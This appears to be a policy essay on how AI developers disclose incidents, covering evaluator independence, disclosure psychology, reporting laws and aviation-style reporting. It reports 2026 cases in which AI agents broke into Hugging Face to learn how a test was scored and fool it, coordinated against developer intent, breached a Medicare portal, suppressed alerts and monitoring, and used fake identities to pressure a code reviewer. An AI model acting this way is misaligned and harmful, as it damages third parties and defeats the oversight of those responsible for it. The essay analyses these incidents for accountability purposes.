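Amodei preferred to compare embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't expel its examiners and they can order it to change. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the industry. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that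 hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw. But most people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them come from the same small community, so a strict rule against such ties might leave only evaluators who are easy to fool.

Legal authority hasn't always kept bank examiners independent either. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what its supervisors had missed. He reported that they had been too deferential to the banks and that some who were stationed inside the banks had come to share the banks' views. Working alongside the people one is checking can have this effect even without payment, and METR's six staff will face that risk for as long as they stay. Rotating them would help, but each newcomer would need time to learn how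 Anthropic works.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved problems that supervisors had already identified, about three times as many as similar banks had, according to the Federal Reserve's review. The supervisors had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them. Their findings were also confidential, as bank examiners' findings normally are, so depositors learned how weak the bank was only when it was failing.

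METR's position is almost the reverse, since it can publish its conclusions but can't order Anthropic to do anything. Publication gives it some protection, because a company that expelled an evaluator after a critical report would draw attention to the report. So far, METR has disagreed publicly with Anthropic on a matter where both thought the immediate risk was low. Finding a serious danger in a model that Anthropic is about to sell would be a harder test of its independence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the power to stop a release.

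## Reporting failures to the public and to policymakers

A developer whose AI system breaks into someone else's computers has to decide whether to tell anyone. An admission gives evidence to critics, regulators and opposing lawyers. A developer that says nothing will look dishonest as well as careless if someone else reveals the incident.

### Revealing bad news first

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when people reveal damaging information about themselves before an opponent can. In 1993 Kipling Williams and colleagues gave mock jurors different versions of a trial, in which the defence revealed incriminating evidence, the prosecution did, or nobody did. Jurors found the defendant more credible and were less likely to convict when the defence revealed the evidence than when the prosecution did.

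Companies can benefit in the same way, depending on their reputation. *Softening the blow* (2014) describes experiments comparing how consumers reacted to the same bad news from a company and from a third party. Companies with a poor reputation suffered considerably less damage if they broke the news themselves, because consumers found them more trustworthy. For companies with a good reputation, who broke the news made no difference. Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, so these companies have more to gain than most from reporting their own failures.

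The benefit shrinks if people see the confession as a tactic. According to *Weathering the crisis* (2016), stealing thunder worked when participants weren't explicitly aware that the organisation was trying to persuade them. In a 2003 follow-up to the mock trials, the advantage disappeared once the opposing lawyer told jurors what the defence was doing. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real cases from Western and non-Western cultures and concluded that the strategy may not work equally well everywhere. Six pairs are too few to show where it fails.

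These experiments compare a company that discloses its own failure with one that somebody else exposes. They leave out the outcome a secretive company hopes for, which is that nobody finds out, and many failures inside an AI laboratory would never become public. The experiments also measure whether people think better of a company that confesses, not whether they should. A company that confesses an hour before a newspaper publishes the story has given very little evidence of honesty, because a dishonest company would do the same.

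### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was the first to tell the public about the most serious incident of 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of the company's systems. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

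OpenAI did not at first know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence the next day that the agents were its own, and it admitted this publicly on 21 July. OpenAI was quick to admit this once it had the evidence, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. The quick admission is therefore only moderate evidence that OpenAI would also report an incident nobody else had noticed.

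OpenAI's first explanation was also partly wrong. OpenAI (2026) announced, as preliminary findings, that its models had been "hyperfocused" on solving a cybersecurity test and had broken in to get the answers. Further details came slowly. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding more, and Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's short update. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report in which it admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

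OpenAI had also asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they published 91 pages on the same day. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents mainly tried to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system, more than to get the answers. This corrected the account OpenAI had given five weeks earlier and is more worrying, because the agents were trying to deceive whatever was checking their work.

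The investigation was narrow, however. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the high-level scope and terms of the work. The three investigators, who took no payment, wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it.

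Wijk and colleagues also had too much material to read themselves. In six days at OpenAI's offices, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 very long records of agents' work. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They had planned to spend only two days there, but they returned twice and revised the report substantially after each visit, so a quicker investigation would have produced a less accurate account.

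In a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, one commenter blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US board that investigates air crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies wouldn't agree.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

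OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email the next day and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then revealed the breach himself. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted him as saying that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information. He described the incident in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*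 that he said OpenAI had taken "way too long".

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find it and at least 29 more to tell Services Australia, and the government took the last 14 to tell the public. More candour would not have shortened the first delay, because OpenAI couldn't report a breach it hadn't noticed. The second delay is harder to defend. OpenAI may have needed time to check its findings, but throughout the last weeks of August it knew about a hole in a government system that an ordinary criminal could also have found. The government also wanted to announce the breach first, and the emails show its staff worrying that OpenAI would do so before they were ready.

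### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had to report a failure of its own in the same summer. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times in late July. The models had internet access, and some of their safety filters were switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

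AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute told GitHub, which hosted the software project, before publishing anything. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered the disclosure on 4 August.

In the report, AISI is unusually frank about its own part in the incident. It admits that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, that nobody had monitored the tests as they ran, and that errors in some runs made the task seem impossible to the agent. These admissions embarrassed the institute and make its account more believable. But AISI exists to find dangerous behaviour in other organisations' models, so the incident also supported the case for its work, a benefit that a company reporting a failure in a model it sells would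 not get.

Anthropic could choose how to respond to this incident but not whether to disclose it. In its first statement, quoted by Axios, Anthropic called for a broader conversation about "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", which drew attention to the testing rather than to the model. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* was harsher, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

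AISI also learned more by taking longer. In August it couldn't say whether the agent had believed that its targets were fictional. In October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reported that the model attacked just as often when AISI replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real, unrelated person.

| | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare breach | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|
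| When the agents acted | Mainly 8–13 July | 19 June | 25–28 July |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review | AISI |
| Who told the public first | Hugging Face, 16 July | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | AISI, by 4 August |
| How fast the organisation running the agents owned up | One day after finding the evidence | At least 29 days after recording the breach, by email to the agency | Within a week |
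| Detail available | 37 pages from OpenAI, 91 from outside investigators | Emails and texts released by the government | A full technical report by AISI |

### OpenAI's list of cases

After the break-in, OpenAI searched its records for other misbehaviour by its agents and began to publish what it found. Fortune counted 19 published cases by 16 October, most from May or June. By mid-November there were 27, according to California's attorney general.

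Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attorney general also alleges OpenAI has told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If that is right, the public list covers at most about a third of them. OpenAI could have good reasons for leaving out the others. It may still be investigating some, giving the affected organisations time to repair their systems after others, or treating some as trivial. But readers can't tell which reasons apply, because a list of published cases doesn't show how the company chose them.

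A growing list of incidents is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that agents are misbehaving more often or that the company is getting better at noticing. A developer that publishes nothing may have safer agents than OpenAI, or it may have searched less thoroughly. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they admit will therefore reward those that don't look for them. The figures would be easier to interpret if OpenAI also published how many agent runs it had searched, what it counted as an incident and how many incidents it had held back.

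Anthropic did some of this for its own incidents. It disclosed three on 30 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and later counted four. Its models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the people who set up the tests had mistakenly connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million records flagged by a first scan, and found no other case as bad. Readers learn how wide the search was, but they have to trust Claude's reading of what other copies of Claude had done.

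### The lawsuit and the federal investigation

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. California wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

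The state also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. A court could count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate one, but the orders and the surrender of profits are probably the larger threat.

Some of the evidence in California's complaint against OpenAI comes from the company itself. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites OpenAI's admission in October that its agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major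 laboratory has found, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. The complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

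The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) covered its first demands in October. The FTC sent each company 50 pages of demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the day the company was presenting its shares to investors. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

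Anthropic announced its own incidents in July, before anyone else reported them, but the FTC still investigated the company. Nobody outside the FTC can say whether the announcement helped cause the investigation.

### Does liability punish candour?

A company lawyer who reads California's complaint could reasonably advise the next developer to publish less. Every admission gives opponents a fact they would otherwise have had to discover, and a frank account of a failure can look like a confession of negligence. *How to tell the crisis* describes a familiar conflict in which crisis managers recommend full and fast disclosure, but organisations hesitate or stay silent because they fear the legal consequences of what a spokesperson says. If the most open developer is also the first to be sued, others will learn to disclose less.

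Supporters of liability reply that companies have little reason to disclose incidents if concealing them carries no penalty. During a state investigation, OpenAI told investigators about three times as many incidents as it told the public, according to California's figures. Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent incidents and lets the people they harm seek compensation.

Both arguments can be right, because the decision depends on whether admitting an incident costs more than hiding it does on average. Suppose an admission costs a company $10 million in penalties and lost business, and exposure after a cover-up costs $50 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, hiding the incident costs $5 million on average, so the company saves money by hiding it. Admitting it would be cheaper if the law cut the cost of admission to $4 million, raised the penalty for an exposed cover-up to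 $150 million, or used inspections to raise the chance of exposure above 20%. Removing all liability would also make admission attractive, but a careless company could then admit an incident, change nothing and do it again.

In 1993 the US Justice Department began to guarantee immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, if no investigation was already under way. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The offer works because the other members face heavy fines and prison, so its success is evidence for imposing liability as much as for offering leniency.

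Some evidence suggests that openness alone can lower legal costs. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that the rate of new lawsuits had fallen from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits. Their study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. The result also may not apply to failures that involve a state attorney general, who is harder to satisfy than a patient who wants an explanation and an apology.

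California's complaint is partly about what OpenAI promised. Bonta calls the company's statements about safety and security deceptive, a charge that would have been harder to make against a developer that had claimed less. This kind of liability discourages false reassurance, and it penalizes an admission only when the admission contradicts the company's earlier public statements. However, a cautious company might respond by making no safety claims at all.

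### What the law requires developers to report

Legislators can make reports compulsory instead of leaving companies to decide whether to report. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already require reports of some incidents, and New York's RAISE Act is due to start doing so in January 2027.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | Much the same incidents as in California | Serious incidents, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure |
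| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |

The EU's reporting deadline is vague, but a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed makes it more specific. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harms.

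These reports are mostly confidential. California exempts them from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. European officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports they receive. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to give details and keeps those details from attackers and rivals. But California's law doesn't guarantee that the state's lawyers won't use the reports.

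How the rules define a reportable incident may matter more than their deadlines. Nobody died or was injured in the break-in at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below California's billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. California also counts a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether July's agents qualify, but the Medicare breach almost certainly doesn't. Europe's code comes closer because it covers serious cyberattacks by a model, but it is unclear whether it applies to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

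None of these duties requires a developer to tell the victim. Data breach laws often require this, but they generally protect personal information, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had taken any from the Medicare portal. A developer could therefore have complied with all three laws without contacting Services Australia.

### What makes pilots report their mistakes

Most laws on AI incidents apply only after severe harm has occurred. Airlines, by contrast, learn much of what they know about safety from near misses, in which nobody is hurt.

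In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly escaped. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

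NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA promises not to use these reports against the people who file them, and normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The promise doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA also sends out alerts and a monthly newsletter based on the reports, so pilots can see that someone reads what they file. NASA has received more than two million reports and says that it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

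The same design could help with some AI incidents. AISI's test was a near miss because a human reviewer stopped the harmful code. A neutral body could collect such cases from every developer and evaluator, remove the names and publish the common causes. The break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify for leniency under aviation's rules, because it harmed someone else.

Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI than in aviation, however. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and anyone in the industry could guess which one had tested a certain kind of agent in a certain month. A report might also reveal how advanced the company's unreleased models are, which could lead a rival to speed up.

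Pilots also have reasons to report their mistakes that companies don't have. They usually know when they have made one, and they will be on board if it happens again. OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach in its records, and the people at risk were Australians. A pilot asks for leniency for a moment's inattention, while a company might ask for it after deliberately saving money on monitoring. It might be easier to extend the promise of leniency to individual engineers, who could report a near miss without deciding for the whole company.

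Aviation combines voluntary reports with investigations that don't need the airline's consent. When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its findings. American law bars the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so investigators can look for causes while courts decide separately who should pay. The critic of the METR and Redwood report wanted this kind of investigation for AI. Companies could still face lawsuits like California's, but a plaintiff would have to prove the case with other evidence.

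### Telling competitors and foreign governments

Developers can also warn one another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. The agreement is voluntary and the exchanges are private, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies tell one another.

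July's incidents show why it matters to report failures quickly, and why that may not be enough. In both OpenAI's test and AISI's, agents were given tasks that were impossible or seemed so, which appears to have pushed them towards cheating. OpenAI's report and the outside investigation explained this in late August, a month after AISI had made a similar mistake. An earlier private warning might have prompted AISI to check its tasks, if OpenAI had understood the problem by then. But OpenAI had already given a general warning by announcing that its agents had attacked another company, and AISI had not yet acted on it when it ran its test with open internet access only days later.

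Governments may also need to warn each other, since an agent that escapes in one country can attack computers in another. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, so that neither would mistake it for an attack. A government could likewise mistake a cyberattack by runaway agents for a deliberate attack by another country.

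A communication channel helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident would also be more awkward to report than a nuclear accident, because the report could reveal how capable a secret model is, and the other side would have few ways to check the report.

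### The *International AI Safety Report*

A minister can't judge how worried to be from news of an incident alone. A government that asks ten experts whether July's break-in makes a larger loss of control more likely may get ten different answers, and can then choose the one it prefers. The *International AI Safety Report* is meant to make that kind of selective choice harder. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominate its advisory panel. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

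The writers set out the evidence for each risk and say where experts disagree. On loss of control, the first edition recorded that some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and some think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is more useful to policymakers than the AAAI panel's 2009 summary, which reported scepticism without explaining it, because they can see that experts are divided and look up the evidence on each side. Writing jointly also means that, as with a joint letter, nobody has to make an alarming claim alone.

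Governments comment on drafts of the AI report, but its writers have the final say. Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line, which gives those summaries more political weight but can also soften their wording. The AI report makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can still accept its account of the evidence.

Its main weakness is that it is slow. The second edition concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a serious loss of control, though they were improving at working on their own. Five months later, hundreds of agents cooperated to attack a company without their developer noticing. This fell far short of what the experts meant by losing control, but it was evidence about the abilities they had been watching. Shorter updates between editions can inform governments of such evidence sooner, if developers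 publish enough about their incidents for outside experts to assess them.
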